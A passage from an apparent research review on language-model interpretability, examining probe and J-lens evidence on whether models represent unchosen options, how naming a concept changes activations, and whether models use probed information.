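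Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best while other paths are still available to the model. However, a model that just continues the text without representing alternatives would probably show the same pattern, because steering towards "3% profit" is easier before the text has mentioned a loss. The steering directions also came from late in the solutions, where the final answer had probably already appeared, so they may mostly encode that answer.

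A second experiment addresses this problem more directly. On ten algebra questions, the researchers trained linear probes to predict, from a single activation, the whole distribution of Llama's final answers, including those it did not end up giving. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on another model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed Llama's text. If the text contained all the relevant information, both probes should have done about equally well. At layer 8, the KL divergence between the predicted and actual distributions was 0.11 for Llama's activations and 0.19 for Gemma's. Always predicting the most common answer gave a divergence of 0.85.

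Another model could therefore get most of the information from the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's activations contain extra information about the answers Llama might give, but Gemma 2 2B is smaller and may understand the text less well.

A probe's advantage over the text can depend heavily on how the text is analyzed. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, 48 tokens into a solution, a probe on the model's activations had a 76% chance of ranking a solution that would turn out correct above one that would not. A classifier based on the words in the text had a 64% chance. But a fine-tuned language model predicted correctness from the same text better than that classifier did, and the paper concludes that the activations do not beat every text-based predictor when the solutions answer different questions. Some signal remained when the comparison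 was between two answers to the same question. Zur and colleagues would have a stronger case if they had compared Llama's activations with the best available text-based predictor.

Sometimes the unchosen answer is the correct one. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* cites evidence from Orgad and colleagues that probes can reveal the correct answer while the model generates a wrong one. It also cites Mehrafarin and colleagues, who recovered the correct answer from written reasoning that ended in a wrong one. Both results depend on a readout finding the right answer, so they raise the previous section's question of whether the model or the probe computed it.

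A model may also settle on an answer well before the text reveals it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, had Qwen3-4B write a few lines about a simple question, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and give its verdict at the end. At each token before the verdict, they calculated

δ = log p(the text continues with "yes") − log p(the text continues with "no"),

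using complete phrases for both answers. They count the model as committed once δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2, which corresponds to 88% against 12%, provided that the preference does not reverse before the verdict. On average, this happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task.

δ predicts what the model will say, not what is true. In eight cases the model committed to a wrong answer, on average about 19 tokens early. δ is also a ratio of output probabilities, so a low value for "no" doesn't show whether the model still represents "no" as a possibility. But the result does suggest that a probe placed just before the answer may come too late to find the options at their most prominent.

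### Thinking of a sport

When the prompt names only a category, the model has to supply the options itself. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. When they applied the J-lens at the colon just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer". They repeated this for 14 categories, such as countries and animals, with ten candidate answers each. The candidates' ranking in the J-lens usually correlated strongly with their ranking in the model's output probabilities, and the correlation increased towards the later layers.

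The model had therefore ranked several sports it did not name, and this ranking was visible before the last layer. But the ranking may only be an early form of the output distribution, which the J-lens should match more closely as the model gets closer to answering. The J-lens and output rankings would agree even if the model had never represented rugby as a candidate and "Rugby" were just a likely word after "sport".

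A high rank for "Soccer" also does not show that the model had already chosen soccer when it was told to think of a sport. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discusses a similar guessing game with numbers. Suppose a model says that it has picked a number and, when asked, answers 7. If the text before the answer is the same in every game, the model's state is the same too, so it cannot hold a different secret number in each game. The model may favour 7 in every game, but this general preference does not show that it chose 7 in any particular one.

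Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the chosen item's J-lens vector with that of an item that had not been among the model's ten most probable outputs. The new item then reached the top five in 88% of trials. This shows that the J-lens vectors influence which item the model names, but not that the model already represented the new item as an option, because the swap would put it in the top five either way.

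### Looking for the state on the other branch

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tried to distinguish a representation of an unchosen option from anything that could be mistaken for one. The work was inspired by a 2007 neuroscience study in which Johnson and Redish recorded cells in the hippocampus of rats that had stopped at a junction in a maze. The cells encoded places ahead of the animal, sometimes along one arm and then along the other. Sion asks whether a language model's activations before a decision contain information about the option it will not choose, but does not claim that models do the same thing as the rats.

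Each prompt describes a small graph by listing its rules. Two actions, A and B, lead through separate chains of states with arbitrary names to different rewards, and the model has to answer with the letter of the better action. If it chooses A in a four-step graph, the states along the two branches are

A → c₁ → c₂ → c₃ → reward
B → u₁ → u₂ → u₃ → reward.

The probe has to pick out u₂, the second state on the branch the model did not choose, from the six intermediate states. Sion had first planned to use the state at the end of that branch, but in all 300 pilot graphs that state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without following any path.

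The model also had to be able to solve the task, since a model that guesses need not represent either branch. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1 32B chose the better action in only 55 to 61% of two-step graphs. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 60 two-step graphs and in 48 of 60 four-step graphs, so Sion used Gemma.

The probe took the activation h at the last token before the answer and gave each candidate state c the score

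s(c) = hᵀ U Vᵀ e(c).

Here e(c) is the average of the model's input vectors for the tokens in the state's name, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. The probe's answer is the state with the highest score. To make guessing harder, Sion tested the probe on pairs of graphs that had the same better action but different unchosen branches. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both graphs. Independent guesses among six states would succeed on 1 pair in 36, or 2.8%.

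Sion fixed the probe and the criteria in advance, then ran the probe once on a sealed test set of 293 suitable pairs. The probe was right on 2.0% of the pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations or path tracing, was right on 19.5%. The probe had to beat four baselines to pass. It beat only one, which used the average of the input vectors over the prompt and got no pairs right.

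### Reading the answer by elimination

Later checks on the development data showed that the probe caused the failure, so the failure is not evidence that the activations contained nothing about u₂. The probe could not reliably identify even c₁, which the prompt directly linked to the action the model had chosen. The names were arbitrary, so their input vectors contained nothing about their place in the graph, and the probe had to learn to match them to the activation.

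Sion therefore replaced e(c) with the model's activation at a point where the state's name appears in the prompt. By then the model has read some of the rules, so this activation may indicate where the state belongs. The new probe identified c₁ about 96% of the time and u₂ up to 82% of the time. In the best configuration, it identified u₂ correctly on both graphs in 69% of pairs.

Sion found a simpler explanation for this result than Gemma representing the path it does not choose. Each graph has just two states at the second step, c₂ and u₂, so a probe that identifies c₂ can get u₂ by picking the other one, without any information specific to the unchosen branch. Sion built a decoder that does this, and it was right on 81.8% of pairs, compared with 68.8% for the direct probe.

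The direct probe may have used real information about u₂, but its accuracy cannot show that it did, even with more data. The same problem affects any experiment in which the options and the choice together determine what the probe must predict. If a prompt offers tea or coffee and the model picks tea, a probe can identify coffee as the rejected drink even if the model's representation of coffee disappeared long before it answered.

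Elimination does not explain the graph results of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues in the same way. Ruling out the path the model wrote still leaves two, the other correct path and the decoy, and telling them apart requires more information.

### A pair of worlds that rules out elimination

Sion then redesigned the task. The unchosen branch now splits into two states, X and Y, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. Each graph has a partner in which X and Y swap roles. The chosen branch, the better action and the list of states are the same in both graphs. The dead ends are as long as the real paths, because in an earlier version the number of times a name appeared revealed which state led to the reward.

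In what Sion calls the late condition, the first rule that differs between the two graphs appears in the prompt after the mentions of X and Y that the probe uses. Later tokens cannot affect earlier activations, so the activations at those mentions must be identical in the two graphs. Sion confirmed that they matched bit for bit in 1,000 pairs.

This implies a limit on how accurate a decoder can be without the activation just before the answer. Suppose a decoder receives only the model's choice, the names X and Y, and the activations for these names, all of which are the same in both graphs. A deterministic decoder must give the same answer for both. But the correct answer is X in one graph and Y in the other, so the decoder is right on at most one of them. If both graphs count equally, its accuracy cannot exceed 1/2.

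Random guessing does not help. Let q be the probability that the decoder answers X and r the probability that it answers Y. These are the same in both graphs, because the decoder receives the same inputs. Its expected accuracy is then

(q + r) / 2 ≤ 1/2,

since q + r cannot exceed one.

To do better than 50%, a probe must use information from the changed rules, which in this design it can get only from the activation just before the answer. Sion notes that even a successful probe would not show that the model had followed the path forwards, because the model could have worked back from the reward or just recorded which rules differed.

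Sion also had to correct the statistics. The original plan was to count the pairs in which the probe was right on both graphs and compare their share with 25%, the rate for two independent coin flips. But a decoder that always gives different answers for the two graphs, in random order, would get both right half the time and both wrong half the time, so it would beat 25% by guessing. In a simulation, the original rule gave a false positive for such a decoder every time. Sion therefore measured accuracy on individual graphs and compared it with 50%.

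The first run was inconclusive. The probe identified u-states no better than chance, but it found c₁ among twelve candidates only 39.9% of the time, below the 80% Sion had required. With 3,000 more graphs and a different layer, it found c₁ 88.6% of the time. Given two states, it picked the one that continued the chosen branch 75.6% of the time. For the unchosen branch in the late condition, it was right 52.1% of the time, which was not detectably better than chance (p = 0.18).

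The contrast with the chosen branch is weaker than it appears, because the 75.6% includes graphs in which the activations for the names could differ. The probe scored 71.2% on the chosen branch in the few pairs where those activations were identical, which came from 26 groups of related graphs. That is still well above 50%, but Sion selected this subset after seeing the results.

The probe's accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 70.3% when the model read the differing rules before the mentions of X and Y. In this order, the activations for the two names could contain information about which one led to the reward. However, a decoder that used only these activations scored 44.5%, and the best control without the individual pre-answer activation scored 51.7%. The probe therefore seems to need both the activation before the answer and the activations for the names. Sion ran these comparisons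 after the planned analysis and did not check separately how well the controls could learn this version of the task.

So Gemma's activations can contain information about the unchosen branch, but the probe could decode it only when the prompt's order was favourable. One possible reason is that, once the model has chosen, it does not need the name of the state that continues the rejected branch. It needs information about which action leads to the larger reward. In exploratory tests on the earlier graphs, linear probes decoded the difference between the two rewards with a score of about 0.93. The model may have kept a comparison of the branches' values at the last position and left information about their routes at the positions where it processed those routes.

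Sion never tested the redesigned task on a new sealed set. If the true advantage were about two percentage points, as observed, even a test with 600 groups of graphs would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it. The only confirmatory result is therefore the failure of the first probe, and the rest is exploratory work by one researcher on one model.

### Choosing between two strategies

In another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the options are strategies instead of paths. In the prompt, they show Sonnet 4.5 a series of its past choices between A and B, ending with A. They then tell the model that the last outcome made it either happy or sad, and ask it to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice and to answer with one letter.

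Both strategies appear in the prompt, but at its end only the appropriate one was strongly present in the J-lens. The J-lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" after a happy outcome, and "switch" and "change" after a sad one. When the researchers swapped the contents for the two strategies, the model's answer changed from A to B after the happy outcome and from B to A after the sad one.

A readout that only repeated the prompt would have shown both words. The model's next output was a single letter rather than either word, so this result is harder to explain as an early form of the output distribution than the ranking of sports is. The J-lens appears to show the strategy the model has selected.

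But the experiment gives little evidence about what happened to the other strategy. The model may have compared both and kept only the better one in the J-space, or it may have gone straight from "sad" to "switch". The swap does not distinguish between these possibilities, because it inserts the other strategy from outside. The weaker strategy could also be present in the large part of the activation the J-lens does not capture. Gurnee and colleagues describe this result as an example with two prompts, not as a systematic test.

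### Why the results differ

These studies looked for different things. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured information about a whole path, Zur and colleagues predicted a distribution of final answers, and Sion tried to decode the name of one state. A model could encode that another route reaches the goal without encoding each step in a form that lets a probe name it. In the four-step graphs, Gemma could reject action B after comparing two rewards, whereas the small models in Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' study had to write out every node of the path they chose.

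The models also had very different training. The small models learned only to find paths, by solving thousands of similar graphs, and may have developed a method that tracks all connections to the goal at once. Gemma is a general-purpose model that had to work out each graph from its description.

The measurements differ just as much. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used activations from all positions in the prompt, while Sion's probe relied mostly on a single position just before the answer. If information about the rejected branch stays at the position where the model first computed it, the first method can detect it and the second may miss it. Timing could have a similar effect, since Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a model's preference can be stable well before it answers. Sion also points out that a model may already have decided when an activation is recorded, even if the recording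 precedes the output.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give Gemma the paired graphs and ask for the full path instead of a letter. If the unchosen continuation then became readable in the late condition, the original task probably did not require the model to keep it. If it remained unreadable at the last position but appeared at earlier ones, the difference would come from which positions the researchers examined.

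### Unchosen but named

Nearly all the options in these experiments appear in the prompt. The graph prompts list every node, the algebra questions give the possible answers, and the strategy task uses the words "repeat" and "switch". The model only has to keep or discard these options, not think of them. This is like asking someone whether the refrigerator has dusty coils or a leak, then checking whether they still represent a leak after choosing the coils.

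Cases in which the model has to produce the rival answer itself are more relevant to the original question about omissions. The question about the actress did not have to include "Robin Tunney", and the request to think of a sport does not mention rugby. But the actress example comes from sampled text, with no measurement of activations, and the ranking of sports may only reflect which words are likely to come next. Neither example provides the kind of evidence that Sion required for a state whose name was already in the prompt.

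## Does naming a possibility create its representation or strengthen one already there?

If a user asks "Could the refrigerant have leaked?" and a readout then finds a leak in the model's activations, the leak may have been there before the question, or the question may have put it there. A mention could change the activations in four ways:

1. It adds a trace of its own words. The prompt now contains "leaked", so the activations carry that word, whatever is wrong with the refrigerator.
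2. It strengthens an active representation. The model already represented a leak weakly, and now represents it more strongly.
3. It triggers construction. The model had not connected this refrigerator with a leak, but the name leads it to combine the description with what it knows about leaks.
4. It converts information already in use. The model was relying on this information in a form that some readouts miss, and the mention leads it to represent the same information in a form it can report.

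Several of these can happen at once, and every mention probably leaves some trace. But only construction would mean that the model had not represented the leak before the user named it.

### Crossing the situation with the name

The fraud email example above varied the word and the situation separately to find out what a probe detects. The same design can show how mentioning a possibility affects the model, if the probe has already passed that test. Here, the description of the refrigerator includes either evidence of a leak (low pressure and an oily residue) or a different explanation (someone has unplugged it). The next sentence either names a leak or does not. The scores below are invented, and 0 means no sign of a leak.

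| Effect of the mention | Neither | Situation supports a leak | Prompt names a leak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a trace | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Strengthens | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Triggers construction | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If the mention only adds a trace, it raises the score by 0.5 whether or not the situation supports a leak. If it strengthens an existing representation, it raises the score by 0.5 for the unplugged refrigerator and by 0.7 for the one with low pressure. With construction, the increases are 0.5 and 0.9. The difference between the two increases is the interaction:

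interaction = (both − situation only) − (name only − neither).

The interaction is 0 for a trace, 0.2 for strengthening and 0.4 for construction. A positive interaction suggests that the model combined the name with the description, but it doesn't show what the model represented beforehand. A researcher who tests only prompts that name a leak will get 0.5 and 0.9 under both strengthening and construction, so she also needs the prompt that supports a leak without naming it. That prompt scores 0.2 under strengthening and 0 under construction.

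The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose that w·h + b, the probe's output before the sigmoid, is −4, −3, −1 and 0 in the four cases. Naming a leak then adds 3 in either situation, so the interaction is zero. The sigmoid turns these numbers into 0.02, 0.05, 0.27 and 0.50. On this scale, naming a leak adds 0.25 for the unplugged refrigerator and 0.45 for the one with low pressure, which looks like strengthening even though the activations are the same.

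Comparing the two prompts that do not name a leak is safer, because no rescaling that preserves order can reverse which of them scores higher. But a cutoff can hide the difference between them. If the researcher counts a leak as present only above 0.3, strengthening and construction give the same result: the leak is absent in both prompts that do not name it and present in both that do. Most of the J-lens results below have this weakness, because they count how often a word reaches the top one, five or ten, and a word at rank 11 counts as absent.

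Distinguishing conversion from construction requires two readouts. A readout of reportable words, such as the J-lens, would give the same scores for both, and would find nothing when the possibility is supported but unnamed. Under conversion, a probe for the information in its other form, or the model's behaviour, would already show the information in that case.

### Measuring before and after the mention

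Because of the causal mask, the score at the end of the description shows what the model represented before anyone named a leak.

The researcher can't simply subtract this score from the one after the question, because the extra text itself could affect the score. It gives the model more positions to work out a cause, and activations at a question mark differ from those at a full stop. She therefore also needs to measure the score after a neutral continuation with the same number of tokens and the same ending. For example, she could compare "Could the refrigerant have leaked, do you think?" with "Could the technician come on Tuesday, do you think?" If the score is 0.2 at the end of the description, 0.9 after the question about the leak and 0.6 after the one about Tuesday, naming the leak accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.7 increase.

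The subject of the neutral sentence matters too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of words. After the single word "shark", the J-lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "submarine". When colours followed a list of animals, a single colour removed most of the animals from the readout.

A sentence about Tuesday could likewise push refrigerator faults out of the J-space, which would make the question about a leak seem to have a larger effect than it does. A question about a worn door seal would keep the model on the subject, but could lead it to represent a leak by association. Using both would show how much the result depends on which one is chosen.

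The question about a leak also both names a leak and asks for a diagnosis. A third continuation, "What could be wrong with it, do you think?", asks for a diagnosis without naming a cause. If this question alone brings the leak into the activations, then asking for a diagnosis is enough to make the model represent a leak, even when the leak isn't named.

### Instructions to think of something

The simplest experiments name something unrelated to the rest of the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models to write a particular sentence and either to think or not to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Lindsey then measured how closely the activations over the written sentence aligned with a vector for that word.

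The models represented the word when told to think about it. When told not to, they represented it less strongly, but still above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had similar effects to telling them to. These results held for every Claude model in the study, from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1. The measurement covers only the written sentence, which doesn't contain the word, but attention can carry information forward from the instruction.

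Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the J-lens. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the same sentence about an old painting that was used in the arithmetic example above. Midway through "crookedly", "orange" ranked first in a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared. Other layers showed "thinking", "imagine" and "focused", which describe the task of thinking about something.

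They then repeated this with many categories and arithmetic problems, and counted a trial as positive if the target ranked first at any layer and position. The rate of positive trials was close to zero without an instruction. When the prompt told the model to think about the target, the rate was substantial and tended to increase with model size. Prompts that told the model to ignore the target, for instance by calling it irrelevant to the task, produced a rate that was much lower but still above zero.

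A painting gives no reason to think of oranges, so these experiments compare the "neither" and "name only" cases. They show that mentioning a concept can make it appear in the J-lens when it did not before. They can't show whether a mention strengthens an existing representation, because the J-lens showed none beforehand.

Naming the target mattered more than the instruction to concentrate on it. In a follow-up, Gurnee and colleagues added prompts that mentioned the target without any instruction about it. A bare mention brought the target to first place in most trials, and an instruction to focus on it raised that rate only modestly. "Whatever you do, do not think about X" gave about the same rate as a bare mention. Calling the target irrelevant was the only wording that lowered the rate well below that of a bare mention, and it did so in every model they tested.

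This last result is evidence that the model responds not only to the presence of the name but also to what the prompt says about it. All these prompts contain the name, but the target appears less often when the surrounding sentence gives the model no reason to use the name.

The results for "fail", mentioned above as a possible sign of self-monitoring, suggest the same conclusion. "Fail" or a related word reached the J-lens top five in 93% of trials when the researchers told the model not to think about one of 40 concepts, and never when they told it to think about the concept.

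The concept itself reached the top five at some copied word in nearly every trial under both instructions. With rates this close to 100%, the measure could not have detected further strengthening. Counting a hit at any layer and position makes this problem more likely, because a brief appearance counts as much as a lasting one.

However, a readout at a single position can miss a concept that the model represents elsewhere. When the model was told to think of citrus fruits while working out 3² − 2, the fruits appeared at one token and the answer at another. At tokens where one of the two was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% for a control that paired readouts from separate prompts.

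A third task, silently counting the characters in each line of a passage, gave a different pattern. For Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers were correct, depending on how the researchers worded the instruction to focus. They suspect that this task is harder to do and to specify. Unlike in the fruit task, the prompt does not supply the answer, so the model has to count.

### White bears

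The white bear effect is the difficulty of trying not to think about something, named after a 1987 experiment in which Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear. In a single preprint, *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for an equivalent in Llama 3.1 8B.

They used 17 concepts and 136 contexts, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They presented each context on its own, with a request ("Include white bear in the description"), and with a ban ("Do not mention white bear"). Another version of the ban described the concept without naming it ("Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions"). They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer. They conclude that forbidden concepts remain highly recoverable from the activations even when the model obeys the ban.

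In one analysis, they averaged the activations over the tokens before applying the probe. At layer 1, the average score was 0.16 for the context alone, 0.79 with the ban and 0.76 with the request. However, they describe the average as covering all tokens except padding, so it apparently includes the activations for the words "white bear" in the ban. The positive training examples, such as "The white bear walked across the frozen landscape", also name the concept. A probe that detected only the words would therefore produce much the same result.

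A second analysis shows how much the words alone contribute. Here Ramnauth and Scassellati averaged only over tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | Context alone | With the ban | With the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 |

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so layer 0 is presumably the input vectors, before the model has processed them. This would explain why the ban and the request have identical scores there, since the same words have the same input vectors. The ban raises the score by 0.583 at layer 0 and by 0.588 at layer 32. The difference reaches 0.810 at layer 4, so processing adds to it, but most of that difference is already present in the input.

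A third analysis used only the last token, which avoids averaging over the name. At layer 3, the score was 0.667 with the ban, 0.389 for the context alone and 0.366 with the request. The ban's higher score may reflect the position of the name rather than a true white bear effect, in which forbidding a concept makes it more prominent than asking for it. In the example prompts, the ban ends with "white bear", while the request continues with "in the description", so its last token is several words away from the name. The effect of the ban also faded in deeper layers, while that of the request persisted.

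Ramnauth and Scassellati rely on the indirect ban to answer the objection that the probe only detects words. The ban raised the layer 1 score from 0.16 to 0.66 without naming the bear. However, it uses the words "arctic", "white" and "mammal", which are closely associated with a white bear. In Mistral 7B, another model they tested, the indirect ban had its largest effect at layer 0, again presumably before any processing. In Gemma 7B the effect peaked at the last layer, where the model could have worked out which animal the description meant. But because the probe can already succeed on the input vectors, this peak does not show whether the model did so.

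The design also varies whether the prompt names the concept, but the situation always suits it. The arctic prompt that doesn't mention a white bear is therefore the "situation only" case. Its score of 0.16 could mean that the model weakly represents a white bear, or it could be what the probe gives for any text. Running the same probe on a prompt about a kitchen would help distinguish these explanations.

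The effect on the model's answers is small. Answers written under the ban were slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers written without any instruction (average similarity 0.285 against 0.273). Answers written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer still (0.297). The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers excluded answers that named the concept only from the group written under the ban on it, which would lower that group's average. Even so, the similarity scores are little evidence that a ban makes a concept more influential.

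Ramnauth and Scassellati do not claim a full white bear effect. Across models and methods, they mostly found the highest scores for requests, somewhat lower ones for bans and much lower ones for contexts alone. This order could result from a trace of the words, from strengthening an existing representation or from constructing a new one.

### Asking without naming

A question can require a concept without naming it, which avoids much of this problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same short passage after one of two questions. For one question, the model had to predict the next word, which required it to take some property of the text into account. For the other, it had to name that property. Since the passage was the same, any difference in the activations over it had to come from the question.

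In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens top ten over the passage. When asked what part of speech the next word would be, the model answered "adjective", and words for adjectives appeared at three positions. In a passage set in the past, "past" appeared only when the model was asked when the events took place.

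Four more examples, on British or American spelling, formality, grammatical number and tone, gave similar results. The property's name appeared at few or no positions when the model had to predict a word, but at several when it had to name the property. The predicted words still fitted the property every time, as when the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour".

The question about parts of speech doesn't contain the word "adjective", so the result can't be a trace of that word. Association might explain part of the result, because "part of speech" could evoke "adjective" as easily as it evokes "noun" and "verb". If "noun" stayed low before an adjective and rose before a noun, that would rule out association.

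Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents and uses the property under both questions, and that the question affects only whether the property's name enters the J-space. This report calls that conversion. But choosing a suitable adjective doesn't require a general representation of adjectives. The model could have raised the probability of each fitting word separately, and formed the category only when asked for it. In that case, the question would have led the model to construct the label. The top-ten cutoff also leaves open whether the label was weakly present all along.

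An experiment with line lengths is more convincing. The model received passages whose lines broke at a roughly constant width. When it continued one of them, it broke the line at about the right place, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When asked how many characters there were, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never wrote a number.

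The researchers then swapped the J-lens vectors of numbers in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties. The answer "46" became "65", and "F" became "S", but the model still broke the line in the same place.

Across eleven passages, numbers almost never appeared in the J-lens when the model continued the text, appeared moderately often when it reported the count, and appeared most often when it had to work out the first letter. The model therefore represents the number in the J-space when the task requires the number itself, not merely when it is about to say it.

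The model must have tracked the length of lines in some form to break them at the right width, and the swap shows that it didn't need the number words for this. The question then led the model either to convert this information into a number or to count the characters from scratch. A researcher could test which happened by altering the representation that controls the line break and checking whether the number in the J-lens also changes.

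A request can also make a model represent something the text does not contain. In seven prompts, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of an item from a category, such as an animal, and not to reveal it yet. The item the model later gave was at or near the top of the J-lens while the model was still processing the request. In the base model, it typically was not. Since the request favoured no particular item, this is better evidence of construction than the experiments on spelling or line length, although there were only seven prompts.

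Other concepts appear in the J-lens even when the model isn't asked about them. When the model read Spanish text, "Spanish" appeared about equally often whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Whether a question makes a difference thus depends on the concept. Gurnee and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism that brings a representation into the J-space.

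### JavaScript as imaginary Python

Another experiment comes close to the crossed design and uses two readouts. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a JavaScript function and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They also tested the same function with a neutral instruction, and tested real Python code. Three other sets used verb tense, part of speech or capitalization instead of programming language. Each set had 24 examples.

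The researchers measured how strongly the J-lens showed "python" over the tokens of the code, and also measured a difference-of-means probe for real Python code after removing the probe's J-space component. Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised that property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, while the probe stayed within about one standard deviation of its baseline. Real examples moved the probe by three to six standard deviations.

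The two readouts also disagreed in the opposite direction. A real sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. A researcher using only the J-lens would have found almost no sign of the past tense before anyone named it, and might have concluded that naming it created the representation. The probe shows that the activations already contained information about tense.

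The researchers derived the probe from real examples, so it may respond to surface features such as Python's keywords or the endings of past-tense verbs. An instruction to imagine something does not change those features. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model represented the imagined property only in the J-space. The model could have represented it elsewhere, along a direction unrelated to these features.

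The experiment also lacks the fourth case, in which the code is Python and the prompt says so. Without it, we cannot tell whether naming a property strengthens its representation when the code already has that property.

Even with that case, the results might not carry over to a hypothesis such as a leak. A past-tense sentence contains past-tense verbs, so the model can keep to the tense by continuing the pattern. Low pressure is only evidence of a leak, so the model has to infer the leak. If it does this without representing the word "leak", the inference should still affect its behavior before anyone names a leak. For instance, it might ask whether the user has noticed any oil near the pipes.

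## Does the model use what the probe finds?

If a model represents a leak and then asks about oil near the pipes, a probe alone can't show whether the representation caused the question.

A model's activations can easily contain information the model does not use, since training does little to remove information that does not worsen its predictions. For example, the word "leaked" indicates the past tense, and a trace of this can persist to the last layer even when tense does not affect the answer.

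Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed the networks for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version, they used only pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

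A probe then had to tell the tense of new sentences, where guessing would be right half the time. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained only on the past tense, and 82.9% when it had been trained in the ordinary way. The results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

Much of this information came from the word vectors, which were taken from an earlier system. When a network started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. A general-purpose language model has learned to continue almost any text, so it probably carries far more information that a given conversation doesn't need. A probe might be able to decode a leak only because the leak would matter in some other conversation.

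### Removing a property

To test directly whether a model uses a property, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Amnesic Probing* to remove the property from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. They studied BERT, an early language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it.

Removing a single direction rarely removes all the information, because other directions may carry it too. The researchers trained a probe, removed the directions it used, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear classifier did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly in this test, where the word itself was visible in the input.

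| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

BERT's predictions depended on information about parts of speech. A probe could also easily decode where a phrase starts, but removing that information did not harm the predictions. Across all six properties in the study, the probe's accuracy did not correlate with how much removing a property harmed the predictions.

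These experiments removed information from the last layer, just before BERT predicts the word. Elazar and colleagues also removed information from earlier layers while hiding the word from BERT. In the middle layers, removing information about where a phrase starts somewhat affected BERT's predictions. BERT may therefore have used this information earlier and merely kept it afterwards, so a null result at one layer doesn't show that the model never used the property.

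Removal can also take out too much. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and even removing that many at random left only 12.3% of predictions correct. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original procedure with two more precise ones. In two of three cases, random removal did more damage than the original procedure, but this did not happen with the newer methods. The idea behind amnesic probing still holds, though conclusions about whether a model uses a particular property may depend on how researchers remove it.

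The opposite mistake is to remove too little. Many studies remove only the direction their probe found, and *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why this can mislead. Suppose an activation stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate, and so can the rest of the model.

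Jiang found this pattern in small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has so far contained an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was about as accurate as the original. In one pretrained model, removing the direction lowered task accuracy by only 0.02%, which would normally suggest that the model did not need it. But removing every direction from which a linear probe could read the answer eliminated almost all of the model's accuracy.

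### Spanish in four tasks

A probe can find the same word in several tasks even if the model uses it in only some of them. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave a Claude model eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. The model had to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through.

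For a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all four tasks. The researchers then swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the tokens of the question. After the swap, the model said the passage was in French. It answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, and "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" when asked for the word for "hello". Across the eight passages, the answers to such questions changed on essentially every trial.

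But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The word appears in the J-lens here even when it has no detectable effect, unlike the numbers in the line-length experiment above, which appeared only when the question required them.
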